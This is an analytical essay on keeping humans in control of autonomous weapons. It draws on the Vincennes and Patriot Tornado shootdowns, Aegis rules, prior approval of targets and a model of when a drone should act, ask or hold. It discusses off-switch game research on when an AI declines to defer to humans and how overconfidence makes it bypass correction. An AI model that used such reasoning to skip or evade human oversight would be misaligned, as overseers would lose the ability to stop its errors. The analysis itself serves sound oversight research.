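Aegis had measured the altitude correctly, and the petty officer's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The petty officer kept repeating the warning on the ship's internal circuit, eventually shouting. Nobody has fully explained the false reports. Medical experts suggested that fatigue and stress had led to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure an attack is coming reject information that doesn't fit.

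The captain's main adviser on air threats could have caught the mistake by glancing at the console in front of him, but he passed the reports on without looking. He later told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew and trusted. The large screens the captain relied on did not show altitude in real time.

Other checks failed too. A sailor looked for the flight in the published timetable and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight was late, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent but may not have reached that conclusion independently.

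The ship's crew also did roughly what guideline G7 calls for from a weapon's users: they alerted a higher headquarters and received explicit approval before firing. But they had reported the aircraft as an F-14, and headquarters could not correct the misidentification by relying on that report. An officer who validates the drone's attack after seeing only the drone's own label for the target is in much the same position as headquarters was.

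Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely that this one piece of information had determined the outcome. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that fighters used, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings. Even at 13,000 ft, it could have attacked. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first false report and the decision to fire. A correct report might have saved the airliner, but this is far from certain.

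US officers were judging a US ship, and the chairman placed the main responsibility on Iran. The finding about altitude is more trustworthy than their verdicts because it comes from the ship's recordings and contradicts what the crew reported.

### When following the rules causes the harm

British and US investigators agreed that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". In the parts of its findings reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US investigation also found no negligence. The French committee fears a different failure, in which a weapon that adapts in an emergency departs from doctrine.

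If the battery had been a partially autonomous weapon (PALWS), nothing would have prompted it to request a new employment framework. Its software would have classified the target as an approved type and the situation as one in which it could fire. The people who wrote the rules had not planned for a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder that flew a little like a missile.

Local directives in the Persian Gulf created a similar problem. They required US ships to label every aircraft that came from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", although airliners left Bandar Abbas every day. The chairman thought the crew would probably have acted the same way even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, because the aircraft would still have counted as a possible enemy. Crist later ordered a correction to the directives.

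Rules can also be applied in conditions they weren't designed for. One of Patriot's engineers told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works much lower down, in crowded airspace. When the Army first fielded Patriot, operators were instructed not to use automatic mode, but the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 weakened that caution.

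G7 doesn't cover this kind of failure, because a drone that follows an outdated framework doesn't exceed any limit or send an alert. Commanders could include the framework's assumptions in its text and make the weapon hold fire or request instructions when one of them fails. A Patriot framework might have included the assumptions that the battery was in direct contact with its headquarters and had loaded all the identification codes. Neither was true on 22 March, and the crew could have known this hours before the Tornado appeared.

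None of this supports letting machines break their rules more freely. To save the Tornado, the Patriot crew would have had to hold fire when the rules permitted them to shoot, and accept a risk to themselves.

### How many seconds, and how many machines

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. It bases the figure on laboratory research, including a 2017 study of drivers in automated cars. People with less than about three seconds cannot form a basic picture of what is happening. More time improves their understanding, but the gains shrink after about seven seconds.

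These figures are a reasonable guide to when a check is impossible, but they don't reliably show when one will work. A driver who looks up at the road can see the other cars, while an officer looks at a symbol that software has put on a screen. The officer may need information that isn't on the screen, and seven seconds is hardly enough time to telephone another battery for it.

ARI also cites research on automation bias, including a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings, to argue that people scrutinise a machine's advice less when they have less time to decide. It says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The British board's figure of about one minute for the decision is more reliable, because the board was investigating that accident and had access to witness statements. The captain of the *Vincennes* had slightly less than a minute for the final decision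 and had known about the aircraft for about four minutes. ARI's five-second minimum would have changed neither outcome, because both decisions already had far more time than that. ARI accepts that time is not enough without training, good displays and a culture that encourages people to question the machine.

An officer who supervises several drones has even less time for each request. The officer in the example needs 120 s for three checks and has 200 s to make them. If two drones send requests at the same moment, the officer finishes the second after 240 s, which is 40 s too late. One officer can deal with both only if the second request arrives at least 40 s after the first.

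Suppose the officer supervises ten drones, and each sends one request at a random time during a two-hour mission. The chance that at least two requests arrive within 40 s of each other is about 40%. In practice the chance would often be higher, because an enemy attack would probably trigger requests from several drones at once. An army that assigns ten drones to one officer therefore needs a second officer on call, or must accept that some requests will go unanswered.

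Volume is less of an obstacle when the decisions are not urgent. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, according to The Cipher Brief, which questions whether exhausted analysts can check so many. That is one every 50 seconds, day and night. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 400 hours a week, or ten people working 40 hours each. At ten minutes each, it would take 50 people. This is expensive but possible, and Ukraine doesn't have enough munitions to attack everything the software finds, so analysts could spend longer on the targets Ukraine selects.

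Boredom may be the bigger problem. If one identification in 1,000 is wrong, an analyst who spends two minutes checking each will work an average of 33 hours to find one mistake. As the software makes fewer errors, the analyst gets less practice at spotting them.

### The Washington hearing and the Minab school

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the notice for a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, mentions growing concern about the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Most of the discussion was about software that recommends targets to people, which most rules on autonomous weapons don't cover.

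Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). In Ukraine, she said, AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes, and the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the software. Mysyshyn wants tests to include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt a system.

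Other witnesses warned against blaming everything on AI. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, said it can also help people verify intelligence and notice changes in images. If commanders decide beforehand how much civilian harm they will accept, the machine works within limits that people set. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the degree of autonomy matters less than how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

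The commission opened with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq. In 2004 a squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told the soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison's decision depended on an expression that few targeting systems would have recorded, so the story is a good example of a person adding information, though it doesn't show how often soldiers judge correctly.

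The witnesses offered arguments and examples but few measurements of how well human reviewers perform. The Pentagon is poorly placed to supply them, because its inspector general found in May that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended. Feldstein asked to what extent the department was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without that verification, nobody can calculate how many bad proposals the reviewers stopped.

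On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators said that US forces had probably carried out the strike. Lawmakers have asked whether AI contributed to it.

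No public evidence establishes that AI helped select the school. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had, and specifically whether the military had used the Maven Smart System, its software for finding targets. The Pentagon had not released its findings by the time of the hearing. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, a report by Iran's Mehr News Agency, quotes a US senator who says there is "no reason to believe" that AI was involved in targeting in the war, but wants to know for certain. ARI cites press reports that in the wider campaign US forces used Maven with Anthropic's Claude model built in, but this doesn't link either system to the school.

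*Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that a week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with concerns about AI-assisted operations that may have gone wrong. Their letter does not establish what happened in Minab.

The strike is also only weak evidence that machines have outpaced the people checking them. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separated them by 2016, and the school had its own website. Someone could have found this out long before the war, whether or not software proposed the target. Outsiders don't know who checked the target, with what information or for how long.

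### Whether oversight at this speed is a fiction

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief asks whether human review has become "a fiction". It argues that reviewers serve little purpose unless they redo the machine's work, and that redoing it removes most of the benefit of using the machine. ARI similarly concludes that people who supervise weapons in combat end up approving whatever the machine proposes.

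The argument doesn't always hold, because checking an answer can take much less time than producing it. On the *Vincennes*, a team of operators used a large radar to track an aircraft, but one look at a console was enough to see whether it was climbing. In the launcher case, the officer doesn't need to search the area again to find out whether friendly shells are about to land there. The Cipher Brief's article accepts that some reviewers catch errors, including obvious ones that software tends to miss, and calls for honesty about where this happens.

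The claim is close to the truth, though, for a missile that leaves the operator 14 seconds to decide. Calling that brief chance to step in "human control" is misleading unless people have also carefully decided when to switch the system on and what it may attack.

Better displays would help when the system's data is correct but people miss it. After the airliner was shot down, the chairman recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest. This would probably have exposed the false altitude reports. It would have done little for the Tornado, because the Patriot display clearly showed the wrong classification. A useful display there would also have shown the reasons for the classification and the main reason to doubt it, such as "no transponder reply; friendly aircraft returning on this route".

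Fewer and clearer questions would have helped with the F/A-18. The officer should have had separate commands for preparing and firing the launchers, so that nobody could give the firing command by accident. For the *Vincennes*, the chairman advised a similarly narrow check, in which a senior officer confirms any report that changes the assessment of the situation just before the captain has to fire. This takes a few seconds and focuses on the most important fact.

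Training would help in all three cases, but only if it includes surprises, because crews learn to fire at every alarm if every alarm in an exercise is real. Some 60 Patriot batteries took part in the war, but only nine enemy missiles reached the areas Patriot was defending, so most crews probably learned what an alarm meant from exercises. The Defense Science Board, quoted in Hawley's 2007 report, wanted crews to practise on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

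A headquarters could go further and slip false requests into its exercises without telling the officers who answer them. If they approved 15 out of 20 requests to attack a disguised ambulance, their commander would know that the check was failing before a drone sent a real request. The exercise should also include valid requests, because officers who refused everything would reject every attack on an ambulance too. Armies could publish the results without revealing much about their tactics, which would provide data for the argument about whether the human check is a fiction.

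The most promising reply is to check the framework beforehand, when officers have days instead of a minute. Someone could have found the broad missile criteria, the missing codes and the routes past the Patriot batteries before the Tornado took off. An officer with a free afternoon could have asked what would happen to a friendly aircraft whose transponder failed on the way home. Before the war, a planner could have proposed the safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended afterward.

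Reviewers of a framework still have to think of the right questions. Few would have guessed that radar interference would make the system detect a missile that wasn't there, or that an order to get ready would cause a launch. Someone also has to review the framework again when conditions change, as they did when the Patriot battery arrived in Kuwait without its communications equipment.

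## Approving alternatives in advance, and when to act, ask or hold

An officer with a free afternoon before the mission can look for mistakes in the framework and also decide what the drone should do if it finds something other than a radar. *Prior approval* means that a commander approves defined alternatives before the mission, which the machine may then use without asking again. If the commander had given approval at six in the evening for attacks on launchers near the box, the drone wouldn't have needed an answer at three in the morning.

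Air-defence forces have dealt with the lack of time in this way for decades.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

The simplest prior approval takes two words. A senior air-defence commander declares a *weapons control status* for a particular area and time, which tells every unit there how freely it may fire. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), a field manual, lists three:

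| Status | What a unit may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Targets it has identified as hostile under the rules of engagement |
| Weapons free | Anything it has not positively identified as friendly, within the rules of engagement and the law |

Weapons tight and weapons free differ in whether a unit may fire at aircraft it can't identify. If a unit is tracking 20 aircraft and has identified 16 as hostile and one as friendly, it may fire only at the 16 under weapons tight, but may also fire at the three unidentified aircraft under weapons free.

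Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the air-defence commander can delegate the choice of status to the tactical level, within limits that depend on the threat and the complexity of the engagements. The Army manual also allows different levels of authority for different threats, so a team leader might be able to approve shots at drones while a general keeps the decision on aeroplanes.

Commanders can withdraw advance approval as long as the radio works. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that requires crews to stop shooting and, if they can, keep missiles already in flight from hitting. A unit that has lost all communications follows the latest published rules of engagement.

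A control status gives little protection to an aircraft that a unit has misidentified. When the Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado in 2003, its equipment showed a missile heading for the battery. Weapons hold would probably not have saved the aircraft, because units may still fire in self-defence under that status.

### The rules an Aegis crew writes

Crews of ships with the Aegis system can give prior approval in much more detail. According to Montgomery, they write if-then rules called "doctrine statements", though these are closer to an employment framework than to doctrine in the usual sense. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the area. Its rules then sort whatever the radar detects by position, altitude, course, speed, response to an identification signal, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. An invented example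 is to fire at any airborne object within 20 km that approaches faster than 600 m/s and gives no friendly reply. The crew should update the rules when the ship enters a new area.

Once its rules are loaded, Aegis can detect, classify and fire without human intervention. NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, says this sequence takes seconds, though in its description operators still select the weapon. The Navy deliberately keeps a person in the sequence, partly through a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. A crew can therefore write the rules in harbour, and the captain can decide at sea whether the system may fire. If a missile will leave only 14 s for a decision, the captain has to turn the key before the missile appears.

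Operators Montgomery interviewed don't trust Aegis enough to let it fire by itself. One reason is that radar can miss real objects and detect ones that aren't there. Another is that operators don't fully understand how the doctrine statements interact.

Two sensible rules can have a bad result together. Suppose one rule labels as hostile any fast, approaching aircraft that doesn't answer an identification signal, and another orders fire on any hostile aircraft within 15 km. Together they would shoot down a friendly jet with a broken transponder. A list of 30 rules contains 435 pairs, so an officer who approves the list line by line may not know what the rules will do together. A better check would be to run a month of recorded air traffic through the rules and look at every aircraft they would have fired on.

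Ship defence is also a poor precedent for weapons that search for their own targets. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot alongside Harpy-class loitering munitions as weapons that can engage targets under defined conditions without a human firing each shot. But in an Army AL&T interview, *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre argues that people who say "we've done full auto before" overlook the crew, who can switch Aegis off when it makes a mistake. He compares an unsupervised weapon that searches for targets to a ship that its crew has set to full automatic, pointed at enemy territory and abandoned.

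The drone can still be given prior approval, but that approval has to be narrower than one for a ship's defences, because there may be nobody to correct a mistake.

### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a fuller document, the *advance control directive*, for weapons that act too fast or too slowly for people to supervise in real time. It is named after the advance care directives that patients have used since the 1970s to refuse unwanted treatment near the end of life. A commander would make decisions while still in contact with the weapon, just as a patient makes them while still able to.

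A team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would first work through scenarios. They would slow down the scenario of a fast engagement to examine each decision, and speed up that of a long undersea patrol to avoid losing concentration. From these scenarios they would derive the weapon's options and the conditions that trigger each one. In the field, the weapon would compare what its sensors detected with the scenarios, carry out the matching option, and give the commander a record once contact resumed.

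The directive would specify what the weapon can do, the terrain and weather in which people may rely on it, the missions it may carry out, what the law requires and how much risk the commander accepts. It would also specify which functions are the manufacturer's responsibility and which are the commander's.

The medical comparison is most useful on consent. A patient's directive carries less weight if the patient had poor information or discussed it only once. Devitt applies this to commanders, who can't be fully responsible for a directive they signed with only partial information. Suppose engineers had tested the drone's launcher recognition only on open plains and didn't tell the commander, who then approved attacks near villages. Investigators could check what information the commander had received, and much of the blame would fall on the people who left out the test results.

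Devitt admits that, despite some successes, there is extensive evidence that care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment. But Devitt argues that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine won't depart from what they agreed.

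The first part of the reply is good, because a commander can leave difficult cases out of the directive, whereas a patient can't choose which illness to get. The second part is less reassuring, because a doctor may notice that a directive no longer fits the patient, but the drone will keep following its directive.

The comparison also fails because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander accepts them for people who were never asked. Devitt notes that commanders risk legal responsibility and lasting psychological harm if a weapon goes wrong. That may make them more careful, but it isn't consent from the people living near the target. Devitt doesn't recommend any particular weapon, and argues only that if using one is justified, it ought to have a directive.

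### What the commander would have had to approve for the launcher

For the drone to attack at 03:00 without asking, its framework would have needed an extra clause:

| Part of the clause | Who settles it before take-off | What the drone can check |
|---|---|---|
| One rocket launcher of a listed type | The commander, within the rules of engagement, after engineers have tested the drone on launchers | It can only estimate the type |
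| Up to 5 km outside the box, from 02:00 to 04:00 | The commander, after the air and artillery staffs confirm that the area is clear | Position and time, exactly |
| Launch tubes raised, with friendly troops in range | The intelligence staff, who supply the rockets' range and the troops' positions | The range, if the positions are current; it can only estimate whether the tubes are up |
| At least 1 km from any listed civilian site | The intelligence staff and the lawyer | The distance, but not whether the list is complete |
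| Ask first; attack without an answer only if the link has failed | The commander | Whether a receipt has arrived |

The staff could have foreseen most of this. They knew that launchers threatened the troops, and the rules of engagement already allowed attacks on launchers. They couldn't have known that this one would appear 3 km outside the box, so they would have had to choose a margin, such as 5 km.

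The original box covers 100 km², and a 5 km margin on every side adds almost 280 km², so somebody would have to check nearly four times as much ground for civilians, friendly units and planned artillery fire. If the staff allowed attacks outside the box only in a strip along the side nearest the troops, they would add 50 km².

Using raised tubes as the sign that the crew is about to fire would also permit an attack on a crew doing maintenance, which the rules of engagement may allow but the commander might not want.

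With this clause, attacking the launcher is no longer a departure, so guideline G7 doesn't require the commander to validate a new framework. The drone also remains a partially autonomous weapon (PALWS), because the commander added the extra area to the framework for this mission only. A complete second framework that the staff kept in reserve would still need an officer's approval at the time.

### Unforeseen cases, old approvals and wide ones

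Nobody can list every situation in advance. Devitt notes that a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War. Officers can abandon a plan that has stopped working, but a machine limited to prepared alternatives can't invent a new one.

A gap in the list is less serious if the drone does nothing new when no clause applies. It keeps looking for radars and asks for instructions, so the gap leads to a missed opportunity instead of a wrong attack. But the drone has to recognise that the case is new. If its software labels a bridge-laying lorry as a launcher, the clause will seem to apply and the drone will attack.

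An approval can also become outdated. The area may be clear at six in the evening and full of friendly engineers by two in the morning. An expiry time helps, as does requiring the drone to have received the latest troop positions within the past 30 minutes. If enemy jamming cut it off for longer, the drone would lose its permission to attack launchers but could still attack radars, as long as its original framework allowed it to continue without contact. Devitt also wants machines to identify differences between what they find and the information in the directive. This would reveal unexpected fog, but not a family that had moved into an empty farmhouse.

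The most likely abuse is an overly broad approval, which a busy commander may sign because a careful one takes longer to write. Limits on the number of attacks, the area and the hours make this abuse harder. A superior could also test whether the commander understands the approval by describing ten situations and asking what the drone would do in each. A commander who gets three wrong shouldn't sign it.

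### A model of acting, asking and holding

A simple model can help a commander decide which cases to approve in advance, which ones the drone should ask about and which it should leave alone. Suppose the drone proposes an attack outside its original limits. Carrying out the attack gains *G* if the proposal is right, which has probability *p*, and loses *L* if it is wrong. Holding is worth 0, so *G* and *L* measure how much better or worse the outcome is than if the drone had not attacked.

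If the drone asks, the delay leaves only a share *s* of the gain. The officer passes a right proposal with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. The average values are:

value of acting = pG − (1 − p)L

value of asking = p × a × s × G − (1 − p) × b × L

value of holding = 0

All the numbers below are invented. The starting values are p = 0.9, G = 10, L = 100, a = 0.95, b = 0.3 and s = 0.8.

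| Case | Acting | Asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −1 | 3.84 | Ask |
| Slow answer (s = 0.2) | −1 | −1.29 | Hold |
| Officer who passes nearly everything (b = 0.9) | −1 | −2.16 | Hold |
| Less harmful mistakes (L = 30) | 6 | 5.94 | Act, by a very small margin |

With the starting values, acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The drone is right nine times out of ten, but a mistake loses ten times as much as a success gains. Acting is better than holding only if the drone is right more than L ÷ (G + L) of the time, or about 91%. Asking reduces the expected gain by 2.16, because of delay and wrongly refused proposals, but it also reduces the expected loss by 7.

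In the slow-answer case, the launcher fires its rockets one by one. If it has fired most of them before the drone attacks, little of the gain is left, but bombing a friendly lorry by mistake is just as bad. The result changes if the gain depends on meeting a deadline and the drone discards late answers. If 20% of the answers arrive in time, asking is worth 0.2 × (8.55 − 3) = 1.11, which is better than holding. This supports including a deadline in the drone's request.

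If the officer approves 90% of the wrong proposals, asking is worse than acting, because the delay does more harm than the check prevents. In this case, the drone should hold. An army could estimate *a* and *b* by running exercises with planted requests.

If the commander approves 60% of the cases in advance and only 2% of these turn out to be wrong, each approved case is worth an average of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. The average over all cases is then 0.6 × 7.8 = 4.68, even if the drone holds in the other 40%. If it asks about those cases instead, and 90% of its proposals are right, the average rises to about 6.22.

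The last figure is probably too high. If 90% was the average for all cases and the commander simply picked out the easy ones, 22% of the remaining proposals will be wrong. Asking about each of them is worth −0.67, so the drone should hold. The total is then 4.68, still better than the 3.84 from asking about everything. To get 6.22, the staff's preparation has to reduce errors in the approved cases without leaving the remaining cases harder on average.

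With the model's starting values for everything except *p*, prior approval is best for kinds of proposal that are wrong less than about 3% of the time. The drone should ask when the error rate is between about 3% and 20%, and hold when it is higher. If answers are slow (s = 0.2), asking is never the best choice, and prior approval is best up to an error rate of about 9%.

Heavy jamming is therefore a reason to approve more in advance, but how much more depends on *L*. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a success is good, the limit falls from 9% to 1%. The model can't determine that ratio, and commanders and allied governments will disagree about it.

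### The off-switch game

The model closely resembles one from AI safety research. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that is designed to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The person knows how good the action would be but can't fully explain their preferences to the robot.

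If the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by asking, because the person lets good actions through and stops bad ones. In the drone's case, a perfect officer who answered instantly would have a = 1, b = 0 and s = 1, so asking would be worth 9, compared with −1 for acting and 0 for holding. Even if the drone is very confident, with p = 0.99, asking is worth 9.9 and acting 8.9. The benefit disappears only when the robot is certain, because then the answer can't change what it should do.

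Besides a perfect human, the result assumes that asking has no downside, that there is only one decision, that the robot can learn more only from the person's answer, and that the robot is unsure what the person wants. The drone's main uncertainty is instead whether this object is a launcher, since headquarters clearly wants to destroy launchers. An officer may not know whether it is one either.

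Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make mistakes. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, they show that

advantage of asking = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here μ is the average value the robot expects, and σ² is the variance, which measures its uncertainty. *r* is how sharply, on average, the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and *c* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Asking is therefore most useful when the robot is very uncertain and the person is good at telling right proposals from wrong ones.

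The fallible person in this model errs mostly when little is at stake. At one setting of the formula (β = 20), the person would approve 62% of the drone's right proposals and less than 1% of its wrong ones, because a wrong one would do so much harm. This assumption is too optimistic for combat, since the Patriot crews and the crew of the *Vincennes* made their mistakes when hundreds of lives, or their own, were at risk.

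Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and allow any pattern of human error. They mention that people may fail because they can't process data fast enough, as in millisecond stock trading. Their values for acting, asking and holding are the same as in the drone model without the cost of delay. (Their main theorem, as printed, multiplies the loss by the probability that the person decides correctly, but the proof uses the probability of a mistake, which is right.)

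Even a perfectly rational person can give a bad answer if the robot has information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may then do better by not asking. For example, the drone's camera might show the launch tubes rising while an officer at headquarters is looking at a picture from two minutes earlier. The officer could reasonably refuse the attack and be wrong. The same paper shows that a robot can always safely defer to a rational person who knows everything relevant, so there is good reason to send the officer the latest pictures. However, simple attempts to encourage deference can backfire, according to the paper.

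Overconfidence is a bigger danger for the drone. Suppose its software reports a 99% chance of being right when the true figure is 90%. It would choose to act because it calculates that acting is worth 8.9 and asking only 7.2, but acting is really worth −1. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a robot dealing with a fallible human will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain. Image-recognition software that gives one label and no indication of doubt is a bad basis for this decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an underconfident robot is ineffective, so exaggerating the doubt doesn't solve the problem either.

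In the off-switch game, the robot itself calculates whether to ask. A drone that did this would be calculating whether to leave its framework, a capability that guideline G6 forbids. The commander and staff should therefore do the calculation before the mission, using error rates from tests, and give the drone fixed rules for when to act, ask or hold.

### What the model leaves out

Legal limits don't fit into this calculation because, in the model, a large enough gain justifies any loss. If *G* were 1,000, acting would be worth 890, even if the proposal was to attack a legally protected hospital. Commanders therefore have to exclude unlawful attacks first and then compare only the remaining options. The expected gain still matters legally, but only in judging whether the harm to civilians is excessive.

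Designers can build a fixed limit into a machine's priorities instead of assigning a very large penalty for crossing it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. "Non-Archimedean" means no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. A ban on attacking listed civilian sites should likewise hold no matter what the drone could gain by attacking.

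The enemy can also change *p*, which the model treats as a fact about the drone. Devitt describes a sensor that identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as a truck with 95% confidence. An enemy who worked out the launcher clause could put raised tubes on a farm lorry and park it among civilians. If such tricks raised the error rate in approved cases from 2% to 10%, the value of each case would fall from 7.8 to −1. Prior approval is especially vulnerable because it has to follow a fixed rule, and the enemy learns something about that rule from each attack. Commanders should keep the clauses secret, change them often and withdraw a clause as soon as they find a decoy that exploits it.

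Each decision can also affect later ones. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies when a person should override a machine if each knows something the other doesn't. It leaves out lasting effects on the situation to get exact results, and the drone model leaves them out too. If the drone destroys the launcher, it can't attack a radar at 03:30, which may put the aircraft due at 04:00 in more danger. The commander has to include this risk when estimating *G*.

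An average error rate also doesn't show the danger of giving the same clause to many machines. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examines the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose 50 drones each use the clause once a night, with a 2% error rate. If their errors are independent, the army should expect about one wrong attack a night. If the errors all come from a shared flaw that appears one night in 50, there will be 50 wrong attacks on that night and none on the others. The average is the same, but 50 wrong attacks in one night could kill hundreds of people before anyone noticed the flaw.

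The other drones could wait until a person had reviewed the first attack, but drones that have lost their links wouldn't know about the attack. A commander who expects jamming could give the clause to only two of the 50 drones. The army would save fewer troops from launchers, but a flaw in the clause could cause at most two wrong attacks that night.
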